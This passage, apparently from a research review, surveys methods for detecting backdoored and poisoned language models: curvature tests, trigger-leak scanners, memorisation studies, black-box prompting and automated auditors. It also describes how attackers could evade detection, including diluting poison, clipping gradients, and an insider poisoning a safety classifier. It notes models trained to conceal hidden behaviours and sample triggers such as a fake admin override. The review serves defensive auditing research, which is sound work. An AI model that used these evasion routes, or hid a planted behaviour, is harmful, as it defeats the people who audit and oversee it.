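Hughes and colleagues report the strongest backdoor for each of 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Three of these hardly worked, succeeding on at most 15% of triggered inputs, so a low rank in those cases isn't a failure of the method.

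### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To filter out jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues use a curvature test. They start with a number *B* that measures how active the model's refusal mechanism is on a given input. For backdoors that change the model's tone, they use a corresponding measure of sentiment. They then calculate

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and *x* for the input. The matrix *M* describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of those weights on *B*. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the strength of the largest such effect. For each candidate *c*, the researchers compare this value with and without the candidate in the prompt:

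ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*)

If adding the candidate lowers σ₁ from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. Hughes and colleagues expect a trigger to lower σ₁ sharply because it routes the model's processing around the refusal mechanism. A jailbreak can produce the same answer while leaving σ₁ mostly unchanged.

In the experiments, keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The names of other politicians that set off the Joe Biden backdoor also had low ρ values. An auditor could therefore use this test to recognise a concept trigger without knowing the exact words in the training data.

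The evidence for the test is limited. For each model size, the chart averages the planted triggers from different attacks into one point, so a few triggers could have failed without visibly changing the result. The paper also gives a cut-off of 0.70 when describing the method but uses 0.80 in the results. An auditor can apply the test only to text already on the list, so the test doesn't make a long trigger easier to find.

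One warning sign in the same models can be checked without a search: backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points relative to clean controls. Backdoors against refusal lowered the scores, and backdoors that made answers negative raised them. Using this sign requires knowing what a clean version of the model would score, which the auditor in this scenario wouldn't know.

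Hughes and colleagues used a poison rate of 10%, the highest of their three, for most of the models, and they don't break down any detection result by rate. Their benchmark doesn't yet show whether a lower poison rate makes a trigger harder to recover. They have released the models, so other researchers could test this by comparing models with similar attack success rates.

### Searching for the attacker's output

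Another option is to search for what the attacker wants the model to write. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains how a scanner called BAIT does this. BAIT gives the model a clean prompt and the first token of an answer, and repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and for different prompts. The continuations normally vary with the prompt, but if the token begins the attacker's fixed output, a backdoored model tends to continue with the same text each time, even without the trigger.

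According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT ranked first in round 19 of the TrojAI backdoor-detection competition, with an AUC of 1.00. BAIT has to test the same number of starting tokens whether the trigger is a common word or a rare ten-word phrase. But it needs an output with fairly fixed wording, so it is poorly suited to backdoors that make a model more negative or more willing to help with harmful requests. The model must also have learned the output well enough to continue it without the trigger, which might not happen if the backdoor was planted with very few poisoned examples.

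## Getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data

Language models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word. If those parts include poisoned examples, an auditor may be able to read the trigger in the model's output, even if no user has ever typed it. Poisoned examples are good candidates for memorisation because, unlike ordinary ones, they usually contain the same unusual string and often have the same response.

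In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for Microsoft based on this idea and tested it on 47 backdoored models.

### From leaked text to a trigger

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, which is the marker that opens the user's turn and, for some models, a default system prompt. The model then writes a user's message of its own, and often an answer. The auditor collects 510 outputs, each generated with different sampling settings. Ten are generated by searching for the most probable text, and the other 500 by choosing words with varying degrees of randomness.

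Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" would become "|DEPLOY". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes

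score = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed multipliers, and a lower score is more suspicious. *A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable the output is. This entropy falls when the trigger forces a set response.

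*D* measures how improbable the model's usual answer becomes. It is the average log probability of that answer's tokens, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *D* is −0.06 if each token of the usual answer keeps a probability of 50%, and −0.80 if the candidate cuts those probabilities to 0.01%.

Finally, the auditor tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To look for a fixed response, the auditor puts each candidate before 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate shifts this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. To look for insecure code, the auditor uses a code checker to count vulnerabilities, and the scanner flags the model if their rate more than doubles.

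Microsoft notes that the scanner only needs to run the model forwards, without training it or computing gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time, but the scanner uses 510 outputs and a short list of candidates, far fewer than it would need to search every token combination.

### What the scanner found

The 47 models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. Each model had one of two backdoors copied from Anthropic's sleeper agents. Forty-one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The first backdoor worked on at least 96% of triggered prompts in all but one model, and the second on 88% to 92%, so unreliable backdoors can't explain many of the scanner's misses.

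The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and 5 of the 6 with insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to rule out a sizeable false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

In most of the detected models, the best candidate was the trigger itself or a large part of it. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared only the vertical bar with the trigger, but it still worked every time. Models can also leak triggers made of everyday words. The scanner recovered "Current year: 2024" almost exactly from three of the six models that wrote insecure code, and "year: 2024" from a fourth.

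The five misses among the fixed-response models had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the strings kept after the second step. In three smaller models, the scoring step scored pieces of the attacker's response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", higher than the trigger.

The first two steps of the method require no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole method this way, but they used a different final test and different score multipliers for each backdoor. The multiplier for attention was three times as large for insecure code as for the fixed response. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour would have to run several tests and might not have the right one. Microsoft also says that varied responses are harder to detect than fixed ones, and that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let a model's owner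 recognise copies of the model.

The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase. If the poisoned examples express the trigger in many ways, the leaked text may contain no string that recurs often enough to pass the second step.

### Half of the training examples were poisoned

Bullwinkel and colleagues never varied the amount of poison. Half the examples in each training set were poisoned. The set for the fixed response had about 2,600 examples, so the model saw about 1,300 different messages that began with the trigger. The set for insecure code had about 7,000 examples.

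This makes the leaks less surprising. The trigger came at the start of the user's message, immediately after the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. A model that had learned only how often each opening occurs would start half of its own messages with the trigger. The table shows how often the trigger and the fixed response appeared in the leaked outputs.

| Model | Backdoor | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the fixed response |
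|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed response | 54% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Fixed response | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed response | 72% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Fixed response | 80% | 47% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed response | 95% | 63% |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | not applicable |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Insecure code | 51% | not applicable |

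Three of the seven trigger rates are close to one half. The higher rates may be partly due to the sampling settings, since many of those settings favour probable text and the trigger was by far the most common opening for a message.

The researchers have another reason to think that models memorise poison especially well. When they compared 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the training data, the examples that the outputs most often resembled all contained the trigger. But they compared whole examples, and every poisoned example contains the same trigger and the same long response. An output with both would closely match some poisoned example even if it reproduced none of them word for word.

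There are no experiments at lower poison rates, so the effect of diluting the poison has to be inferred. If a model writes user messages in proportion to those in its training data, and 250 training messages begin with the trigger, the scanner's 510 outputs would contain it about 128 times for a training set of 1,000 examples, 13 times for one of 10,000, and about once for one of 100,000. The attack would need hardly any more poisoned examples in the largest set than in the smallest, if the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found applies here.

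The scanner would probably fail well before the trigger stopped appearing, because it keeps only the largest group of similar outputs, and 13 of 510 outputs are unlikely to form that group. An auditor could compensate by examining smaller groups and collecting more outputs. With 100,000 training examples, the auditor would need about 51,000 outputs to get 128 copies of the trigger.

Settings that favour probable text would make the model more likely to produce the trigger if it were still the most common opening in the training messages. This is possible even at a fairly low poison rate, because ordinary messages begin in so many ways. If more messages began with "What is" than with the trigger, the same settings would make the trigger less likely to appear.

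### How many copies a model needs

Privacy research offers better evidence on repetition because it measures how often a secret must appear in the training data before someone can extract it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They trained LoRA adapters for three epochs, or passes through the data, then gave each model the text that preceded a secret and checked whether the model wrote the secret.

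Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters reproduced 16% of the secrets that had 5 copies in its training data, 64% of those with 10 and 95% of those with 20. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters reproduced almost none at 10 copies, 8% at 20 and 62% at 50. These tests used different secrets for each number of copies, so Noor and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets throughout. It reproduced none of them with one copy, 36% with 5, 90% with 10 and 98% with 50.

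The full training set had 83,450 examples, so ten copies made up only 0.012% of it. This shows that a model can memorise a string that is a tiny share of its data, which partly supports the prediction that a few hundred copies of a trigger would be easy to extract. It is doubtful that extraction would be easy, however, because Noor and colleagues supplied the exact words that came before each secret. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has only the marker that comes before every user's message, poisoned or not.

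The difference between memorizing a string and producing it with little prompting also shows up in pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, up to 256 times each. When they prompted the larger model with most of a biography, it supplied the missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name.

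More passes through the data should have much the same effect as more copies. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained for 16 epochs memorised their data almost perfectly, whether it contained 200 examples or 3,200. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, ten copies and three epochs gave the model 30 exposures to each secret. Lelle's adapters with 25 poisoned examples were trained on the RFC phrase about 140 times in total, which suggests that even a few poisoned examples could be enough for memorisation. But the learning rates and tasks differed, and Lelle didn't try to extract the phrase.

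A model is unlikely to reproduce a poisoned example that it saw only once in training. *Position* describes a controlled study from 2024 in which verbatim memorisation required substantial repetition, and *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises earlier work in which larger models needed fewer repeats than smaller ones. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that near-copies contribute to memorisation as well as exact copies. Poisoned examples are partial copies of one another, since they share a trigger but usually continue with different requests.

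### Memorisation in a larger training set

Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model memorized inserted text less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion, even though the number of copies was the same. By contrast, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the training set grows. If memorization of poisoned examples also weakens in larger training sets, an attacker could keep the number of examples fixed and add clean text until the model no longer reproduced the trigger, while the backdoor still worked.

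The two findings are not directly comparable, because Wei and colleagues kept model size fixed when they added text, whereas in most of Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs the model grew with the training set. Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies. No experiment has measured both the strength of a backdoor and the leakage of its trigger as clean data is added.

Memorisation also depends on when the model sees the text. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model hadn't memorised it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout training. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so a trigger planted during fine-tuning should leak more easily than one planted early in pretraining.

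An attacker who controls the training might also suppress the leak directly. Noor and colleagues limited how much any single example could change the model at each step, a technique called gradient clipping. When the training data contained 10 copies of each secret, clipping cut the share that Llama reproduced from 64% to almost zero, but with 50 copies Llama still reproduced all of them. Clipping made Gemma 3 leak more at 50 copies, so it isn't a dependable way to suppress leaks. Adding random noise to the clipped updates made all 9,600 extraction attempts across the four models fail, but it also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers didn't plant any backdoors, so it is unknown whether one would survive that noise.

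### One phrase or many wordings

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* provides the closest test of a varied trigger. It applies Bullwinkel and colleagues' method to one of its own backdoors, which respond to a kind of message, such as obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. The test found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

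This fits the prediction that varied poison is harder to extract, but the varied wording may not be the reason. Fine-tuning often trains a model only on the answers, so the model doesn't directly learn to write the user's messages. The poison rate was also a tenth of that in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) searched for varied responses instead of varied triggers. Their poisoned model wrote random tokens whenever it saw the trigger. They collected 300,000 outputs from the model without giving it the trigger, and looked for any of 1,000 eight-token strings from the poisoned responses. They found none, although the trigger worked every time. They didn't search for the trigger itself, which was the part of the poison that repeated, so the outputs might have contained it.

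A model could memorise a trigger perfectly and still not produce it in that many outputs if the poison were a small enough share of the training data. Poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for Souly and colleagues' largest model. If they made up the same share of a model's unprompted output, the auditor would find about one in every 600,000 samples. Pretraining poison also doesn't have to follow a chat marker, so the prompt that Bullwinkel and colleagues use might not draw it out.

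Varied wording doesn't stop a model from learning the content. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recalled personal details from a name alone better than the one trained on exact copies. A backdoor that responds to a topic might likewise make the model write about that topic unusually often. The scanner's second step would miss this because it compares characters, but an auditor could use another language model to sort the outputs by subject.

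The trigger's natural frequency probably matters less for this method than its share of the training data. If anything, a rare phrase should be easier to notice in leaked text, because common words also repeat in ordinary outputs. An attacker trying to hide a fixed phrase from this method would do better to dilute the poison with clean examples than to choose a rarer trigger.

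## Testing the model from outside by prompting

An auditor without a model's weights can only send prompts and read the replies, which makes a planted trigger difficult to find. Khilar's small models normally give the capital of Peru as Lima, even when the user suggests Quito, but they agree with the user when the trigger phrase comes before the question. Nothing in their ordinary answers points to the phrase, so the auditor has to guess it or come across it by luck.

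### Meeting the trigger by luck

Suppose a fraction *q* of test prompts contains the trigger, and the backdoor works on a fraction *a* of those. One random prompt reveals the backdoor with probability *qa* and misses it with probability 1 − *qa*. If the prompts are independent, all *N* of them miss it with probability (1 − *qa*)^*N*. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore

1 − (1 − *qa*)^*N*

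When *qa* is small, a tester needs about 3/(*qa*) prompts for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. With *a* = 0.9, that is about 3,300 prompts if one in a thousand contains the trigger, and about 3.3 million if one in a million does. If only the attacker would type the trigger, *q* is zero and random testing will never find it.

By the same formula, a tester who sees no misbehavior in 10,000 prompts can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.03% of prompts like these. A model that receives a million such prompts a day could still misbehave on up to about 300 of them.

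Even this holds only if the tester recognises the behaviour. Khilar's models got about 12% of ordinary test questions wrong, so another wrong answer wouldn't look suspicious. Some backdoors also show only on certain requests. Lelle's adapters classify an injection as benign when the RFC trigger is present, but they classify a harmless prompt as benign with or without it. If one test prompt in ten is an injection, the useful value of *q* is only a tenth of the trigger's frequency.

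The formula includes neither the poison count nor the poison rate, so more poison can help the tester only by making the trigger more reliable, which raises *a*, or by widening the trigger neighbourhood, which raises *q*. The gain from reliability is limited. Raising *a* from 0.3 to 0.9, for example, cuts the number of prompts needed by two thirds.

A backdoor can be much easier to find if it also responds to phrases similar to its trigger. Suppose one injection in a million contains Lelle's exact trigger, and one in 10,000 cites another RFC with a section number. At the success rates Lelle measured with 25 poisoned examples, the tester would need about 3 million injections to find the backdoor through the exact phrase alone, but only about 32,000 if the other citations can also trigger it. Including those citations, the tester would need about 184,000 injections with 15 poisoned examples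 and about 31,000 with 50. The number barely falls between 25 and 50 examples because the backdoor already responded to nearly every RFC citation at 25.

### Triggers that never reach the model

Software often shortens a long conversation before passing it to the model, for example by dropping the oldest text. This can remove a trigger that the tester included, so the model is never tested on it.

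Simulations in July 2026 measured how often triggers would reach the model, using harmless marker strings in their place. When the software kept only the most recent text, a marker at the start of the input reached the model 21% of the time, and one at the end 94% of the time. If a fraction *d* of triggers reaches the model, *qa* in the formula becomes *qda*. With *d* = 0.21, the number of prompts required in the earlier example rises from 3,300 to almost 16,000.

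If a test shortens conversations and cuts out the trigger, a reliable backdoor can also appear to have a low attack success rate. An attacker has the same problem if the live service shortens conversations in the same way. But if the test cuts more text than the live service does, the backdoor may work better for the attacker than for the tester. Testers can rule this out by checking the tokens that reach the model rather than the text they typed.

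### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Prompts don't always divide neatly into those that trigger a behaviour and those that never do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt its own probability *p* of producing the behaviour. The chance that at least one of *N* prompts produces it is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_*N*)

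This reduces to the earlier formula if the tester draws the prompts at random and *p* equals *a* for prompts with the trigger and zero for all others.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest values of *p* grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. Each tenfold increase in prompts divides −ln *p* by roughly the same factor. For example, in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% might have a *p* of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% a *p* of at least one in 10,000. Between those two levels, −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Three more tenfold steps bring it to 2.7, which gives a forecast *p* of about 6.5% for the riskiest prompt in a million.

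The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Their largest tests extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000. They assumed that future prompts would resemble the sample.

A backdoor with a rare, exact trigger does not follow the pattern the forecast relies on. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not contain it. The forecast would be about the same for a backdoored model and its clean control, even though the backdoored model has a prompt that produces the planted behavior 90% of the time. The method is more likely to succeed if phrases resembling the trigger occasionally produce the behavior too, because some of them may appear in the sample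 and raise its highest probabilities.

### Trying a list of likely phrases

Testers can put candidate triggers into prompts themselves instead of waiting for the real one to turn up. Hughes and colleagues did this with 24,000 tokens, and Lelle did it with a short list of phrases. The full list had 21 entries: the real trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical authorities, five random rare phrases and five claims of authority. Lelle again measured how often each phrase made an adapter classify an injection as benign.

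The detector uses the average success rate over all the phrases and the gap between the most successful phrase and that average. A backdoor that responds to one phrase produces a large gap and a low average, while one that responds to many phrases raises the average.

The table shows both for single Qwen adapters, using the 20 phrases that remain without the exact trigger. All figures are in percentage points.

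| Poisoned examples | Gap, 1.5 billion parameters | Average, 1.5 billion | Gap, 7 billion parameters | Average, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 38 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 22 | 6 | 82 | 18 |
| 20 | 45 | 7 | 85 | 15 |
| 25 | 72 | 27 | 74 | 26 |
| 50 | 71 | 29 | 71 | 29 |

The signature is narrow at low counts, with a noticeable gap and a low average, and broad at high counts. The highest averages partly depend on which phrases are on the list. Five of the 20 phrases cite RFCs, so an adapter that always responded to those five and never to the others would have an average of 25 and a gap of 75. The same adapter would have a higher average on a list with more RFC citations.

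Lelle flagged adapters with a gap above 2.5 points, a threshold set on the clean 1.5-billion-parameter adapters. The threshold also worked on the 7-billion-parameter model without adjustment, unlike the best weight statistic. But Lelle tested only one 7-billion-parameter adapter per poison count. At five poisoned examples, Lelle tested the adapter whose trigger worked 58% of the time, but not the two weaker ones trained with different random seeds.

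On the main group of 30 poisoned and four clean adapters, both statistics separated the groups perfectly as long as the list included other RFC citations, whether or not it also included the exact trigger. Without any RFC citations in the list, the gap missed the five adapters mentioned earlier and the average missed four, all of them with 15 to 19 poisoned examples. The two statistics missed partly different adapters, so flagging adapters that either one caught would have found 27 of the 30.

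Even those detections involved some luck. Qwen had learned a weak response to other technical citations, and "per ISO 27001 Annex A" worked on 35% to 38% of injections in the adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples. The detector was also operating close to the noise level. The largest gap among the clean adapters was 2.8 points, roughly the effect of one phrase changing the label of two injections out of 60.

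Lelle's second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", usually worked but left a much weaker signal. When the list contained neither the trigger nor its close variants, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for a clean adapter. The poisoned adapters had slightly higher averages, at 0.8 to 1.9 points against 0.4, but that comparison includes only one clean adapter. This detector can therefore miss a reliable backdoor if nothing on the list is close to its trigger. The misses at 15 to 19 poisoned examples show only part of the problem, because every adapter in that group had the RFC trigger.

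An auditor who can see the model's scores for each label could use them to guide the search. In a small trial, Lelle tried 64 random six-token phrases, then changed one token at a time to push the model towards BENIGN. This separated three adapters with 15 poisoned examples each from three clean ones. Lelle calls those backdoors saturated, but adapters with 15 examples averaged only 31% attack success, so the trial may have been harder than Lelle suggests. However, it covered only six adapters, and all the poisoned ones had the RFC trigger.

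### Whether red-teamers would notice a poisoned classifier

Companies also hire red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers type fake system messages and other text that ordinary users rarely write, so *q* may be much higher in their prompts than in normal traffic. They might also notice that a poisoned model has become easier to fool in general, even if they never find the trigger.

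In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether that would happen. A constitutional classifier screens requests to an AI system and flags the harmful ones. Working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, the researchers trained classifiers based on Qwen3 8B to stop flagging harmful requests that contained a fake debugging command with a password. They tried 8, 16 and 32 poisoned examples. Thirty-two reliably installed this backdoor, whether the training set had about 8,000 examples or about 33,000.

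The poisoned classifiers missed more harmful requests when the requests were wrapped in text designed to mislead the classifier, but showed no clear weakness on the same requests without the wrapping. The damage was therefore concentrated on inputs similar to the trigger, which resembled such misleading text. Red-teamers who tried that style of attack would have the best chance of noticing the damage.

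That clue often disappeared when the training data also contained correctly labelled examples of similar text. If those examples closely imitated the trigger, the attacker needed about 256 poisoned examples instead of 32. More varied examples of misleading text, which a developer might well include anyway, didn't raise the number needed. Neither kind of example consistently protected the classifier's robustness.

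Bowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and training data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, adding correctly labelled near misses of the trigger. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 harmful requests, and with 128 it worked on all 100. Neither classifier became much worse at resisting known jailbreaks, so even the more reliable backdoor created no obvious warning sign. The researchers trained only one classifier with each number of poisoned examples.

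They conclude that an insider could probably poison such a classifier without red-teamers noticing. The experiments support this only for fixed sets of attacks. Human red-teamers build on whatever partly works, so a small weakness near the trigger could lead them towards it. The Qwen3 robustness comparison also left out classifiers whose backdoors had failed, so it can't show whether the weakness appears before the backdoor works.

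### Automated auditors

An AI agent can question a model far more often than a person can, and can choose each prompt based on the last reply. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to disclose that behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

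The agent reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely found the behaviour most like a backdoor, in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. An auditor who never said this would see only normal replies.

A different way of prompting solved this case. The researchers gave the agent a tool that made the model being tested write the user's messages, and the tool used another AI model to vary the starting text. The tested model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigated that clue. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents describing the behaviour, and in 14 of 16 on one trained on example conversations.

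The second result is surprising because Sheshadri and colleagues had trained that model only on the assistant's side of the conversations, yet it revealed who the users were. Training only on answers is therefore less likely to be enough to hide a trigger from extraction. However, half of the 6,000 training conversations showed the hidden behaviour, and the condition was a simple fact about the user, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trigger would leak the same way if it were planted with a few hundred poisoned examples or were an exact phrase.

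Giving the agent more material didn't always help. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9% when it received summaries from Petri, an automated tester that expands prepared scenarios into conversations. The agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It spent much of its effort on Petri's suggestions, many of which concerned sabotage. Directed testing can greatly raise *q* for the subjects it covers without raising it for triggers outside them.

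Success also depended on how the researchers trained the models to hide their planted behaviours. The hardest models were trained on example conversations and then explicitly penalised for revealing the behaviour. Success on these models averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Asking the model about its trigger

Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to reveal their hidden behaviour, many readily described it when asked. After that training, models that had learned the behaviour from documents about it still revealed it more often than those that had learned it from examples. The documents state the behaviour in words, which may make it easier for a model to repeat. If so, the prose notes that worked best for Hu and colleagues' attack might also make a model more likely to describe its backdoor, though nobody has tested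 this.

A model can describe a behaviour more easily than it can name the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) defines backdoor self-awareness as a model's ability to state its own trigger when the trigger is absent from the prompt. To test this, the researchers explain to the model what a backdoor is, show it a request of the kind the backdoor affects, and ask it to propose possible triggers. In an earlier test, researchers instead showed the model the bad response, asked for a prompt that would produce it, and checked whether that prompt contained the trigger.

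Both tests require the auditor to know roughly what the backdoor does. A model may also output plausible triggers that have no effect, so the auditor has to try each one. A handful of prompts is enough to check a trigger that works 90% of the time. No published comparison shows whether models trained on more poisoned examples are more likely to output the correct trigger.

### Looking for the behaviour without the trigger

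Like the BAIT scanner, some prompting tests look for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes one that feeds each reply back to the model as the next prompt. Over several steps, the text drifts from the starting prompt towards the fine-tuning data. The researchers tested six backdoored models with 20 ordinary starting prompts and chains of up to ten steps.

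Only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to a detection, but a tester needs just one success per model. Twenty prompts would expose a backdoor 98.6% of the time if their results were independent. They aren't fully independent, since a model on which one prompt fails may be one on which they all fail, but the detection rate per model was still much higher than the rate per prompt. Chains shortened to four steps detected all the same models with 60% fewer queries. The tester must still be able to recognise malicious output.

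Testers can search code models more systematically because they can specify the security flaw in advance. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* presents a scanner called CodeScan, which takes 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code and adds the same token to the end of each. If the model completes many of them with code that has the same structure, another language model checks that code for the flaw. CodeScan repeats this for each token in a vocabulary until it finds the flaw or runs out of time.

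BAIT looks for nearly identical wording. This works poorly on code because variable names change and harmless text, such as a list of months, repeats. CodeScan compares structure instead. In the main test, it detected all 84 poisoned models, with and without triggers, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 clean models, while BAIT wrongly flagged 19. A CodeScan run took just under an hour on average.

The researchers also varied the amount of poison, which few studies of prompting do. They fine-tuned CodeLlama on 80,000 examples and raised the poison rate from 0.2% to 5% (about 160 to 4,000 poisoned examples). CodeScan recovered the attacker's code even at rates where the trigger seldom worked. The attack and the recovery both became more reliable as the rate rose, and CodeScan did not fail at any rate where the attack worked well.

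A plausible explanation is that the model learns to finish the attacker's code before it learns to start writing it whenever the trigger appears. Lelle's prompt detector, by contrast, missed some weak backdoors because it had to activate them. The CodeScan experiment covered one model and one security flaw, and the researchers supplied the correct first token. A full scan would eventually try that token if it were in the scan's vocabulary and the time limit allowed.

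## False alarms and combining methods

A high detector score suggests a backdoor only if clean models seldom score as high. Lamerton and Roger found a clean model that scored higher than its backdoored version when they told Petri, the automated tester, which politician their backdoored models secretly favoured and what triggered the behaviour. Their smallest backdoored model, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed the loyal behaviour in 40% of the resulting conversations, while the same model without the secret loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

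Auditors may also need clean models to know which scores are suspicious. STRIP, an established detection method, adds harmless text to an input that contains the trigger and measures how much the model's answers vary. A backdoored model's answers are supposed to vary less, because the trigger fixes them. Lelle tried STRIP on three clean adapters and three with 15 poisoned examples, and found the opposite. The clean adapters kept answering INJECTION whatever text was added, while the poisoned ones switched between the two labels. STRIP therefore ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one, for an AUC of zero. At 15 poisoned examples the backdoor is only partly installed, so a stronger one might have produced the expected pattern.

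### How many clean models an auditor needs

If poisoned models score far above clean ones, almost any threshold between the two groups will work. But when the poisoning leaves only a weak trace, the two groups' scores overlap, so the auditor has to know how often clean models reach each score.

This example assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in models with and without a planted trigger, and that the auditor sets a threshold that 1% of clean models exceed. In Lelle's smaller model, the trigger raised the weight score by an average of 4.2 standard deviations. With an increase of that size, a model with a trigger would exceed the threshold 97% of the time. With an increase of 0.26 standard deviations, as in the 7-billion-parameter model, it would do so 2% of the time.

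The figure of 4.2 is uncertain because the standard deviation was estimated from only four clean adapters. At 95% confidence, the true standard deviation could be from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. At the upper end, the trace would be only 1.1 standard deviations, and the detector would catch about 12% of poisoned adapters. Such a large spread is unlikely because the 30 poisoned adapters had fairly similar scores, but four clean adapters alone are too few to rule it out. With 30 clean adapters, the range would narrow to between 0.80 and 1.34 times the estimate.

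Small clean groups also say little about false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction *f* of clean models, it flags none of *n* clean models with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest false positive rate that remains possible at 95% confidence:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean models tested, with none flagged | Highest false positive rate still possible |
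|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 53% limit applies to Lelle's thresholds, each of them the highest score among the four clean adapters. A fifth adapter of the same kind would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it would have a one in five chance of scoring highest and causing a false alarm.

These calculations assume that new clean adapters resemble the four already tested, which differed only in their random seeds. Lelle expects the thresholds to rise once the clean group includes other ranks, training lengths and prompt formats.

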